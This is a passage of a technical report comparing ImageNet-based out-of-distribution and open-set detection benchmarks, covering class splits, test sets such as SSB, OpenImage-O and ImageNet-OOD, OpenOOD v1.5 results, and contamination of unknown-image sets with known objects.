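| CCR (%) at a false positive rate of | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, softmax | 32.6 | 54.9 | 67.8 |
| P1, background | 34.2 | 51.9 | 66.3 |
| P1, entropic open-set | 40.9 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| P2, softmax | 18.9 | 44.3 | 68.3 |
| P2, background | 11.1 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
| P2, entropic open-set | 23.3 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| P3, softmax | not reachable | 54.0 | 77.7 |
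| P3, background | 24.1 | 54.3 | 76.4 |
| P3, entropic open-set | 29.8 | 56.8 | 76.3 |

One entry is missing because, on P3, the softmax network gave more than 1% of the OOD images (over 82) a probability that the computer rounded to exactly 1. No threshold below 1 could therefore bring the false positive rate down to 1%.

The results support the designers' view of P1. P1 has lower closed-set accuracy than P3, but with the entropic open-set loss, cutting the false positive rate from 100% to 10% lowers its CCR by only 1.7 percentage points. The same cut lowers CCR by 18.8 points on P2 and 19.5 on P3. It is less clear whether P2 or P3 is harder. P3 loses slightly more in points, but P2 loses a larger share of its closed-set accuracy (28% against 26%). P3's many distant unknowns may be one reason it does not stand out as the hardest.

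Training on negative images helped most on P1, where the task was already easy. At a false positive rate of 10%, the entropic open-set loss beats plain softmax by 11.8 points on P1, but by only 3.3 on P2 and 2.8 on P3. When Palechor and colleagues tested on new images of the negative classes, both losses that train on negatives outperformed softmax. Learning to reject those classes did not reliably help the network reject other classes outside the ID list.

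Even on P1, the gain from training on negatives depends on when training stops. Palechor and colleagues propose choosing the epoch with a validation score that rewards high confidence in the correct class on known images and low confidence on negative ones. For plain softmax on P1, this selects epoch 20, where CCR at a 1% false positive rate is 54.3%, compared with 32.6% after 120 epochs. The entropic open-set loss reaches 53.5% at its own best epoch. Stopping early gave softmax about the same result as training on negatives, but lowered its closed-set accuracy by 1.1 points. The method still needs negative images for validation, and on P2 it lowered softmax's CCR at the same false positive rate from 18.9% to 13.4%.

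A follow-up study, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor et al., 2024), combined the same three losses with five ways of processing a network's outputs or features after training. The entropic open-set loss improved almost all of them. As before, most methods handled the negative classes well but the unknown classes poorly. Bisgin and colleagues also warn that many papers reduce the curve of CCR against false positive rate to a single number without explaining how they computed it, so their results can't be compared.

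### How the NegPrompt paper reuses the protocols

Li and colleagues later used the protocols to test NegPrompt, their method of learning text inputs that mean roughly "not this class". These negative prompts have nothing to do with the negative classes above. The paper has four splits under the heading of hard OOD detection. Three take the known and unknown classes of P1, P2 and P3, and Li and colleagues added the fourth:

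| Split | ID classes | OOD classes | ID / OOD test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-1 (from P1) | 116 dogs | 166 non-animals | 5,800 / 8,300 |
| Split-2 (from P2) | 30 hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals | 1,500 / 2,750 |
| Split-3 (from P3) | 151 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes | 7,550 / 8,200 |
| Split-4 | first 100 classes | remaining 900 classes | 5,000 / 45,000 |

Li and colleagues use far fewer training images than the original protocols. They use 16 per ID class, or 1,856 for Split-1, compared with 116,218 for P1.

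The negative classes are missing from both training and testing. Leaving them out of training makes sense because NegPrompt learns only from ID images. But they could still be used as ordinary OOD test images for a detector that has never trained on them, and they include the closest unknowns available. In P2, the known classes include hunting dogs such as the beagle and the bloodhound, and the negative classes include 31 other hunting dogs, such as the golden retriever and the cocker spaniel. Split-2 omits all 31 and tests on animals such as zebras, bears and otters, with the eight toy dogs as the only domestic breeds. Split-1 omits the foxes and wolves, so its test is to distinguish dogs from objects and food.

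Restoring the negative classes would require no new images, since ImageNet has 50 validation images for each class. It would add 3,350 OOD images to Split-1, 1,550 to Split-2 and 4,850 to Split-3. Testers should report results on these images separately from results on the original unknowns, because a single average would not show which group causes the errors.

The label "hard" also contradicts the purpose of P1, which its designers meant as the easy case for detection. MCM's results in the NegPrompt paper support this, with an FPR95 of 9.17% on Split-1, compared with 56.40% on Split-2 and 33.05% on Split-3. Averaged over all four splits, MCM's FPR95 is 25.83%, well below its 42.74% on the usual far OOD sets with all 1,000 ID classes. Li and colleagues attribute the generally better results on the splits to the smaller number of ID classes.

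P1 was hard because models had to name the breed, but the reuse doesn't test this. A detector could confuse all the terrier breeds with one another and still get a perfect result on Split-1. Li and colleagues report AUROC and FPR95 for the splits but give classification accuracy only for the full ImageNet-1K list.

Split-4 covers all of ImageNet-1K and takes the first 100 classes as ID. The usual class order follows WordNet's ID numbers, which tend to keep related concepts together. These 100 classes run from tench, a fish, to goose, and are mostly birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. The next class, black swan, is OOD. The 900 OOD classes include only 21 birds and nine fish. Even if a detector accepted every image from those 30 classes, this would add just 3.3 percentage points to FPR95. MCM's FPR95 on this split is 4.73%, so Split-4 mainly tests whether a detector can tell the ID animals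 from mammals and man-made objects.

### ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20

The two small class lists that Ming and colleagues built, one including the Swiss mountain dog and the other the timber wolf, are still widely used. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, a 2025 survey, describes a common set-up for near OOD detection in which the two lists alternate as ID and OOD. Testing in both directions takes little extra effort and shows whether a result depends on which list is ID.

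| AUROC (%) | ImageNet-10 as ID | ImageNet-20 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, fine-tuned CLIP | 98.31 | 97.70 |
| Mahalanobis, CLIP image features | 85.60 | 89.94 |
| MCM | 98.71 | 98.09 |

The test can expose a weak method, as the Mahalanobis results show, but good methods score too close to the maximum to compare well. With ImageNet-10 as ID, MCM is 1.29 points below a perfect AUROC. *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extends MCM by adding neutral phrases to the softmax, so that an OOD image can match something other than an ID name. It reports 99.19% with ImageNet-10 as ID and 98.71% with ImageNet-20 as ID. These gains are about half a point, and because the test has only 30 classes, a different choice of classes could easily change the results by as much.

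FPR95 leaves more room for improvement. Lee and colleagues' method lowers it from MCM's 5.00% to 3.1% with ImageNet-10 as ID, and from 12.91% to 6.2% with ImageNet-20 as ID. A paper that uses this pair should therefore report both measures with each dataset as ID, along with results on a larger test.

### A larger split between sibling classes

Noda and colleagues argue that both older designs are saturated. They say ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are saturated because they have too few classes, and the protocols of Palechor and colleagues because their known and unknown classes are too far apart in meaning. The second criticism fits P1 better than P3, where MCM's AUROC is 90.34% in the NegPrompt version.

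Their replacement, ImageNet-X, divides all 1,000 classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, with 25,000 test images on each side. They group the classes by their immediate parent in the ImageNet hierarchy, which gives 558 groups, then split each group in half and combine the halves into two equal sides. For instance, the dalmatian is ID and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is OOD.

Not every class can have a sibling on the other side of the split, because at least 116 of the 558 groups must contain a single class. Otherwise the total would exceed 1,000 classes. Even so, ImageNet-X is much harder than the older splits for detectors based on CLIP. Noda and colleagues tested nine such detectors, and AUROC ranged from 67.42% to 80.95%, with MCM at 74.32%. The longer ID list probably explains part of the difference from ImageNet-10.

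The ranking of the methods also changed. LoCoOp, which learns its text inputs from a few ID images, beat MCM by about three points on a mixture of far OOD sets but did slightly worse than MCM on ImageNet-X.

Noda and colleagues then added covariate shift equally to the ID and OOD classes in ImageNet-FS-X, which includes newly collected photographs, pictures in other styles and corrupted images. AUROC fell for all nine methods, by between 3.7 and 7.3 points, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the tests with and without the shift. Changing the classes, however, did affect the ranking.

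### Choosing a split and recording its classes

The right split depends on which errors matter in use. For a system that has to identify certain dog breeds and will also receive images of other breeds, P2 with its negative classes as OOD images is much closer to the task than Split-1. Split-1 is reasonable if the unknown images will mostly show unrelated objects, but its results should not be reported as "hard" OOD detection. ImageNet-X suits a general comparison between methods because it covers many subjects and splits sibling classes between the known and unknown sets.

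However the classes are divided, a tester should read the class list before running any experiments. Near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook" belong on the same side of the split unless the application has to distinguish them. It also helps to count the OOD classes that have a close relative among the ID classes and report results on them separately. In P3, this would separate the 48 unknown classes that share a group with known classes from the 116 that do not.

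A single split can favor one method by chance. Swapping the known and unknown classes gives a second result from the same images, and several random splits of the same sibling groups show roughly how much the results vary. A trained detector must be retrained for each split, while MCM needs only a new list of class names. Splits being compared should have the same number of ID classes, because otherwise the effect of class count is mixed with the effect of similarity between known and unknown classes.

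A record of a split should list classes by WordNet ID, because class names are ambiguous. P1 and P3 both have an unknown class called "crane", but it is the machine (n03126707) in P1 and the bird (n02012849) in P3. P3 also has two classes called "maillot".

IDs can also be wrong, so it is safest to record both the class name and the ID and check that they agree. The published list for ImageNet-20 gives "frilled lizard" the ID n02391049, which belongs to the zebra in the lists of Palechor and colleagues. It gives "zebra" the ID n01631663, which in ImageNet is the eft, a young newt. Someone who builds the set from the IDs instead of the names therefore still gets a zebra, but gets an eft in place of the frilled lizard. Lee and colleagues reprint the list with the same mismatches.

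For a vision-language model, the exact wording matters too. ImageNet-10 calls two of its classes "horse" and "antelope", but their IDs correspond to "sorrel" and "impala" in the lists of Palechor and colleagues. MCM computes its scores from these words, so two testers with identical images could get different results. A useful record therefore has one line per class, as in this example based on P2:

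| WordNet ID | Class | Role | Text given to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| n02088364 | beagle | ID | "a photo of a beagle" |
| n02099601 | golden retriever | OOD, other hunting dogs | none |
| n02085620 | Chihuahua | OOD, toy dogs | none |
| n02114367 | timber wolf | OOD, other animals | none |

If a detector trains on some of the negative classes, the record should label those classes as used in training, and their results should stay separate from those for classes that appear only in the test. The record should also include the file names of the test images and, for a random split, the list that the draw produced, because a seed alone may not reproduce that list in another version of the software.

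## Taking unknown images from outside ImageNet-1K

Testers can avoid training new classifiers by keeping all 1,000 classes as ID and taking the OOD images from elsewhere. But they must then find images that show none of these varied classes and watch for covariate shift between the two sources.

### The conventional four sets

Papers on ImageNet-1K usually report results on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, the four far OOD sets on which Ming and colleagues tested MCM. The developers of MOS, the trained detector compared with MCM earlier, assembled these sets in 2021. For three of them, they started with a larger collection and picked classes they believed were absent from ImageNet-1K.

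- iNaturalist has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species. They come from the 2017 release of a dataset built from iNaturalist, a project in which people share sightings of wildlife.
- SUN has 10,000 images from 50 classes of natural scenes, such as forest and iceberg, taken from the larger SUN database.
- Places also has 50 scene classes, including ocean, sky and hayfield, taken from the larger Places365 dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues count 9,822 images.
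- Textures is a complete dataset of 5,640 images, with 120 for each of 47 patterns, such as "striped".

Most of these images are far from ImageNet-1K because they are a different kind of picture. ImageNet sorts photographs by the object they show, but a landscape often has no main object and a texture image may show only a surface. The plant photographs are closer because each has a subject, but ImageNet-1K has very few classes of wild plants, compared with hundreds of animals. A detector can therefore reject many of these images without telling similar objects apart.

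Some categories treated as "far" overlap with ImageNet-1K classes. "Hayfield" overlaps with "hay", and the texture "honeycombed" with "honeycomb". Some later tests therefore drop four textures, leaving 43 textures and 5,160 images.

A second weakness is the narrow range of subjects. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) object that sets such as iNaturalist, SUN and Textures each come from one domain and lack the variety of images a deployed system would meet. The usual four-set average makes this worse, because two of the sets show scenes. If a method lowers FPR95 by 20 percentage points on both scene sets and changes nothing on the other two, the average still falls by 10 points.

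### OpenImage-O

OpenImage-O covers subjects beyond plants and scenery because its images were selected individually rather than from a short list of classes. Its 17,632 images come from the test set of Open Images, a large general collection of photographs, and human labellers judged them to be OOD for ImageNet-1K.

This variety makes the set harder to exploit. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that OpenImage-O's creators worried about "hackability", where a detector can do well by fitting a limited range of OOD images. For example, rejecting pictures without a central object would help on SUN and Places but much less on OpenImage-O.

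The set has no OOD classes to break results down by, so a tester who sees a high FPR95 has to look through the accepted images to find the cause. It also comes from a different collection than ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues warn that this can introduce hidden covariate shift.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) stays within the ImageNet family to reduce this problem. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) keeps all of ImageNet-1K as ID and takes the unknown classes from a processed version of ImageNet-21K, which omits small classes and keeps about 11,000. The paper then uses WordNet to choose an easy set and a hard set of 1,000 classes each, with 50,000 images per set.

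The rule starts from the path distance between two classes, which is the number of steps from one to the other along the branches of the WordNet tree. Two classes with the same parent are two steps apart, one up and one down. For a candidate class u, the total distance to the ID list is

$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u, k)$$

where d(u, k) is the path distance between u and the ID class k. Vaze and colleagues sort the candidates by D and select the two sets from the sorted list. Classes with small totals are hard and classes with large totals are easy.

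Because D adds up all the distances, it measures closeness to the ID list as a whole, not to the most similar ID class. Suppose the list has only three dog breeds and the violin. A viola is 2 steps from the violin and 15 from each dog, for a total of 47. A cat is 7 steps from each dog and 15 from the violin, for a total of 36. The cat therefore ranks as harder, although people often can't tell a viola from a violin in a photograph. Using the smallest distance instead of the sum would rank the viola as harder, because its smallest distance is 2 and the cat's is 7. ImageNet-1K has many dog breeds, so the sum similarly favors unknown classes near the crowded parts of the tree.

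The sum also tends to be lower for general classes than for specific ones. Take an ID class whose total distance to the ID list is S. A sibling outside the list is just as far from the other 999 ID classes and 2 steps from this one, so its total is S + 2. Their shared parent is one step closer to each of the other 999 and one step from this one, so its total is S − 999 + 1, or S − 998. A child of the ID class is one step farther from each of the other 999 and one step from this one, so its total is S + 1,000. Applied literally, the rule ranks the parent as harder than the sibling. But a parent such as "frozen dessert" can include pictures of an ID class such as "ice cream", so its images may not be OOD.

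Vaze and colleagues tested the two sets with a ResNet-50 and the maximum logit score (MLS), which is the classifier's largest raw output before softmax. AUROC was 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard set. ARPL+, a method that needs extra training, reached 79.3% and 74.0%. The choice of unknown classes mattered much more than their number, as going from 1,000 randomly chosen classes to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

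SSB's easy set is still hard compared with iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Using a different ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 89.57% for MLS on those three datasets, about 11 points above the result on SSB's easy set. Many images in the easy set contain ID objects, which lowers the measured AUROC, and the rest still look like ordinary ImageNet photographs.

As with ImageNet-O, results for models trained on ImageNet-21K labels need separate treatment. Vaze and colleagues found that models with higher classification accuracy generally had higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. A vision transformer did not follow this trend on either set, but its pretraining data had included some of the classes meant to be unknown.

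### Was the selection rule poorly specified?

Palechor and colleagues complain that Vaze and colleagues "do not specify their criteria to select unknown classes" beyond mentioning visual similarity in their supplement. Palechor and colleagues present their WordNet-based protocols partly as an answer to this.

The original paper doesn't support the complaint as worded. Vaze and colleagues define the path distance, the sum and the sorting in the main text, and they say they aim to capture similarity in meaning. *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, a workshop abstract on the same sets, also gives the WordNet hierarchy as the basis. The confusion may come from the benchmark's smaller tests on birds, cars and aircraft, where Vaze and colleagues set the difficulty by visual attributes such as the shape of a bird's bill.

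It is fair to complain that Vaze and colleagues don't fully describe how they selected the classes. After the sorting step, they write only that they select two sets of 1,000 categories. Presumably they took the two ends of the list, but they don't give ranks or explain how they handled ties and concepts with more than one parent in WordNet. Using the published class lists is therefore a more reliable way to reproduce the benchmark than rebuilding them from the rule.

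The version of SSB-hard now in common use is slightly smaller than the original. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 49,000 images in 980 classes, 20 fewer classes than the original, and give no reason for the change in their description. Dadalto, in *Dataset Card for SSB (hard) for OOD Detection*, credits Bitterwolf and colleagues with the OOD split, so the reduced version may come from them. Removing the missing images, which make up 2% of the original set, can change FPR95 by at most about 2 points and probably changes it by much less. Still, a half-point difference between two papers means little if they used different versions.

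### How OpenOOD v1.5 groups the sets

In the OpenOOD v1.5 package, Zhang and colleagues combine five sets into one standard test for ImageNet-1K:

| Group | Set | OOD test images |
|---|---|---|
| Near | SSB-hard | 49,000 |
| Near | NINCO | 5,879 |
| Far | iNaturalist | 10,000 |
| Far | Textures | up to 5,640, depending on the version |
| Far | OpenImage-O | 15,869 |

NINCO contains 64 OOD classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of its images for ID objects. Zhang and colleagues reserve 1,763 OpenImage-O images for tuning, so their version is smaller than the original. The ImageNet test does not include SUN or Places.

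Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them, not by meaning. They argue that with 1,000 varied ID classes, it is hard to say which unknown classes count as near. Their approach gives "near" a practical definition, but it also means that the lower AUROC on near sets is partly a result of the grouping, so it isn't independent evidence that similarity in meaning makes detection hard.

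The reported score for a group is the unweighted average over its sets. NINCO therefore counts as much as SSB-hard in the near average, although SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images, so testers should also report the two sets separately.

For detectors with adjustable settings, the software can pick the values that give the best AUROC on 5,000 ID images and the reserved part of OpenImage-O. Because these OOD images come from a far source, the chosen settings may suit far images better than near ones. Tuning this way is still a clear improvement on earlier work in which researchers tuned their methods on the test images.

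For researchers with less computing power, the package includes ImageNet-200, which has 200 ID classes and the same OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues use the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of artwork and other unusual renderings of ImageNet objects. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* describes ImageNet-200 as the first 200 classes of ImageNet-1K. The two lists differ because those first 200 classes are all animals and ImageNet-R's are not, so testers should take the list from the software.

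### Main findings on the standard test

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none performed best on every dataset. Methods that were strong on small datasets often lost their advantage on ImageNet. The best ImageNet results came from applying post-hoc detectors to a normally trained classifier rather than from special training.

Five post-hoc detectors on the same ResNet-50 show how differently the two groups can behave. MSP uses the maximum softmax probability as its score. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing a score. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with a measure of how far an image's features depart from those of the training images.

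| AUROC (%) | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 |

ASH beats the simple MSP score by 10.5 points on the far sets but by only 2.2 points on the near sets. ViM and KNN score higher than MSP on the far sets but lower on the near sets.

Zhang and colleagues describe near and far AUROC as roughly proportional, so progress on one probably helps the other. Their full table supports this only in part. Of the 18 post-hoc detectors other than MSP with ImageNet-1K results, six beat MSP on both groups, four lose on both, and eight do better on the far sets but worse on the near ones. Choosing a detector from far results alone would therefore often mean choosing one that does worse than MSP on hard images.

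The classifier's training also has a large effect. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised near AUROC from 76.02% to 77.49% with MSP and from 78.17% to 82.16% with ASH, the best near result in the study. A newer architecture didn't reliably help. Two vision transformers had about 5 points higher classification accuracy than the ResNet-50 but no clear advantage in detection, and ReAct and ASH did much worse on them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc detectors suit the convolutional networks they were designed for.

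The experiments also included two large pretrained models with simple scores. On far images, CLIP, used without training on ImageNet, did much better than an ordinary classifier with the same kind of network, but the comparison on near images was inconclusive. DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled images, did better than the ordinary classifier on both near and far images when given a linear classifier trained on ImageNet-1K.

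### The full-spectrum test

The full-spectrum test keeps the same OOD sets but adds unusual-looking images of ID classes to the ID side. These come from three sources:

- ImageNet-C has photographs with artificial damage, such as noise or blur. Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 images evenly from 15 types of damage at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in other styles, such as paintings and toys, from 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes.
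- ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set of ordinary photographs. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.openood*, it has 10,000 images, ten per class.

The additions bring the ID set from 45,000 standard test images to 95,000, so they make up more than half of it. Near AUROC falls by more than 10 points for most methods. The table shows three detectors, all on the same ResNet-50. GradNorm scores an image by the size of certain gradients in the network, and SHE compares the image's features with a stored template for each class.

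| AUROC (%) | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

MSP goes from best to worst of the three on the near sets. MOS falls the least of all the methods, from 72.85% to 66.17%. It sorts classes into broad groups before separating them, which may help it recognise an odd-looking dog as some kind of animal. SHE, on a network trained with AugMix, had the best near result overall, 69.66%.

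Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept the altered images because a person would not call a blurred dog an unknown object, and because a system that rejects such images loses the benefit of the classifier's ability to classify them.

The second reason is weaker when the classifier gets many of the added images wrong. The ResNet-50's accuracy is 76.18% on the standard ID images but 54.35% on the full-spectrum ID side. If the second figure covers all 95,000 images together, the classifier names only about 35% of the added images correctly. An alternative approach, failure detection, aims to reject any image that the classifier would get wrong, whether its class is known or not. By that standard, a detector would be right to reject the other 65%, but the full-spectrum AUROC would penalize it for each of those rejections.

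The right standard depends on what happens to rejected images. If they go to a person who looks for new classes, a blurred photo of a dog wastes their time. If rejection only keeps the system from acting on a wrong label, rejecting a badly blurred dog can be the right choice. So a report on the full-spectrum test should include the accuracy on the altered images and, ideally, the share of correctly classified altered images that the detector rejects.

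### The state of the leaderboard

*A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the website for the OpenOOD package, hosts six leaderboards. Two cover small-image datasets, and four cover the standard and full-spectrum versions of ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. According to the site, it covers more than 35 methods and their combinations, and researchers can submit new methods. The only dated announcement on the site is the launch in June 2023.

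Newer papers use the same test sets but often run their own comparisons. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), for example, compares OODD, a recent competitor, with its own method, which looks at which objects tend to appear together. With a vision transformer, the co-occurrence method's AUROC is 2.13 points higher than OODD's on the standard test and 3.51 points higher on the full-spectrum test. With DINOv2, the gains are 0.71 and 3.40 points.

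For these comparisons, the researchers trained a new classification layer and ran every competing method on the resulting models. This makes the comparison within the paper fairer, but the results are not directly comparable with leaderboard entries that use published classifiers unchanged. Ranking first on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a method is currently the best. Someone choosing a detector should use the leaderboard to find candidates and then test them on a single classifier.

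### ImageNet-OOD

The full-spectrum test measures sensitivity to covariate shift by changing the in-distribution images. Yang and colleagues changed the out-of-distribution images instead. They built ImageNet-OOD to differ from ImageNet-1K in its classes but as little as possible in anything else. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes, or about 50 per class. All the images come from ImageNet-21K, whose creators collected images in the same way as for ImageNet-1K.

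Yang and colleagues started from the same processed version of ImageNet-21K as SSB and removed classes in several steps:

1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes with all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet. This takes out "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream.
2. They removed every class of living thing. WordNet mixes biological categories with everyday ones and misses some of the links between them. "Herbivore", for example, is not an ancestor of "cattle" in the tree, though its images include cattle.
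3. They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as new examples of an ID class. If the only ID classes were "dog" and "vehicle", a classifier might in effect learn "animal" and "vehicle", and a cat would then be an unusual animal instead of an unknown object. To prevent this, they widened each ID class as far as the tree allowed without merging it with another ID class, and excluded everything inside the wider class.
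4. They spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes from the rest by hand. They looked at the WordNet neighbors of each ID class and at 50 random images per class, and left out classes that people can't reliably tell from an ID class. "Viola" went for this reason, and so did "aqualung", because nearly all of its images show a scuba diver, which is an ID class.
5. They spent another six hours removing images that looked mislabeled.

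The classes in ImageNet-OOD range from fried eggs to capacitors. The dataset is less useful for testing detectors on lookalike species, because the second step removes all unknown animals and plants, even though animals make up a large part of the ID list. The third step also removes some close relatives of ID classes. ImageNet-OOD therefore tests semantic shift cleanly but leaves out the hardest cases.

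### Do detectors respond to content or to appearance?

Yang and colleagues used the new set to test what detectors respond to. They compared ImageNet-OOD, which has new classes in familiar-looking images, with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in new styles. A detector of unknown classes should reject images from ImageNet-OOD and accept those from ImageNet-R.

A direct comparison would be unfair if one set were farther from ImageNet-1K overall. Yang and colleagues therefore measured each image's distance from the closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on another photo collection. They divided each set into 100 subsets of images at similar distances and computed each subset's AUROC against ImageNet-1K, using the scores of an ordinary ResNet-50.

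AUROC rose with distance on both sets. But at similar distances, newer detectors such as ViM, ReAct and the energy score (which combines all the classifier's raw outputs into one number) separated ImageNet-R from the standard ID images more strongly than they separated ImageNet-OOD. They were better at flagging a painting of a known object than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP showed this tendency less.

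The comparison depends on the distance measure. Changes of class and changes of style have no common unit, and a different feature network might match the subsets differently. Two further checks don't rely on this distance. In one, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the image's rank relative to ImageNet-OOD fell by 38.4% with ViM and 39.6% with ReAct. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

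The other check used untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about classes, so a detector built on it can separate two sets only by how the images look. The detectors still responded strongly to covariate shift, which shows that a good detection result doesn't require recognizing what the images contain.

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 network architectures and found that the newer detectors improved very little on MSP for ImageNet-OOD. They attribute much of the progress on earlier benchmarks to how detectors handle misclassified ID images. Suppose a classifier gives a beagle the wrong breed with low confidence. MSP may reject the image, which counts as an error when the task is to find new classes. A detector that relies less on the classifier's confidence accepts the beagle and scores better, without being any better at rejecting unknown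 objects. Relying less on confidence also makes it worse at failure detection.

Some results from other tests count against the broader claim that newer detectors hardly improve on MSP. ASH beat MSP by 4.67 points on the near sets with Zhang and colleagues' AugMix-trained network. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, with one vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over the NINCO classes, compared with 51.9% for MSP. Both gains are large and were measured on images that resemble ID classes. However, most NINCO images come from sources other than ImageNet, so covariate shift could explain part of the second gain. NINCO also has many animals, which ImageNet-OOD leaves out, so the two tests may disagree simply because they cover different subjects.

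*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* instead measures sensitivity to covariate shift separately, using SSB for changes of class and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for changes of appearance. It also proposes outlier-aware accuracy, a measure that accounts for the tension between classifying altered images correctly and detecting them. On this view, a detector that reacts to style is not necessarily faulty, but its users need to know that it does. The result from Yang and colleagues is still a serious concern for systems meant to find new classes.

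### The test sets compared

For all the sets below, the full ImageNet-1K class list is ID. Sizes are from the original releases, and the last column says either why the creators built the set or which OpenOOD v1.5 group it belongs to.

| Set | Source of images | Size | Selection rule | Intended difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | iNaturalist 2017 | 10,000 images, 110 species | Plant species believed absent from ImageNet-1K | Far |
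| SUN | SUN scene database | 10,000 images, 50 classes | Natural scenes believed absent from ImageNet-1K | General test, mostly far |
| Places | Places365 | 9,822 images, 50 classes | Scenes believed absent from ImageNet-1K | General test, mostly far |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 5,640 images, 47 patterns | Whole dataset; some versions drop four patterns | Far |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images test set | 17,632 images | Human labellers judged the images OOD | Varied subjects, far |
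| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Large total WordNet distance to the ID classes | Easier half of SSB |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes; now 49,000 and 980 | Small total WordNet distance to the ID classes | Near |
| NINCO | Mostly iNaturalist, plus other datasets and websites | 5,879 images, 64 classes | Classes and images checked by hand for ID objects | Near |
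| ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 31,807 images, 637 classes | WordNet filters, then classes chosen by hand | Semantic shift with little covariate shift |

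## Removing known objects from the unknown images

The classes in the iNaturalist, SUN and Places test sets were chosen because they were believed to be absent from ImageNet-1K. But a photograph can also show objects that its class name doesn't mention. If an image labeled OOD shows an object from an ID class, the benchmark is contaminated, and a detector that correctly accepts the image is marked wrong.

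### How ID objects get in

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the OOD class itself overlaps with an ID class. A picture of a hayfield shows hay, which is an ID class, so the whole hayfield class has to be removed. In incidental contamination, the OOD class is acceptable but a particular image also shows an ID object. Photographs of table knives sometimes include a plate, and the "striped" images in Textures often show a zebra. Someone has to check every image for incidental contamination, because dropping classes doesn't solve it.

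Categorical contamination is easy to spot in a pair such as "hayfield" and "hay", but many cases are less obvious. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) includes "rainbow lorikeet" as an unknown class even though "lorikeet" is an ID class, and ImageNet-O includes pickles even though "cucumber" is an ID class. Removing every ancestor and descendant of the ID classes in WordNet catches some of these overlaps, but it misses "police dog", which has no parent or child among the other dog classes. Most "police dog" images show German shepherds.

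Galil and colleagues applied a longer series of filters to their candidate classes, but their test images, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call COOD, were still 38.2% contaminated.

### Contamination rates in common test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured contamination by drawing 400 random images from each of eleven test sets and checking them for ID objects. This report has not yet described three of those sets. Species contains iNaturalist photographs of 1,316 species that its creators believed were absent from ImageNet-21K. IN-1K-OOD has 1,000 classes drawn at random from ImageNet-21K. 360OpenSet has the 360 classes that were in the 2010 ImageNet challenge but not in the 2012 version.

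| Test set | Images with an ID object (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| COOD | 38.2 |
| IN-1K-OOD | 32.1 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Much of the contamination in the top two sets comes from whole categories that overlap with ID classes. In Places, "ocean" and "lagoon" mostly show seashores or lakeshores, and "underwater" mostly shows coral reefs and scuba divers, all of which are ID classes. The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly matches the ID class "mushroom". In Textures, dropping the four patterns that match ID classes by name lowers the rate only to 20.0%, so most of its contamination comes from ID objects that happen to appear in images of other patterns.

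OpenImage-O and iNaturalist are the two cleanest sets, the first because human labellers judged its images one at a time, and the second because it consists of plant photographs from only 110 species. The inspection did not cover SUN, which may not be clean, since it consists of outdoor scenes like Places.

Choosing classes far from the ID list in WordNet doesn't prevent contamination either. SSB-easy has a higher contamination rate than SSB-hard, even though its classes are farther from the ID list.

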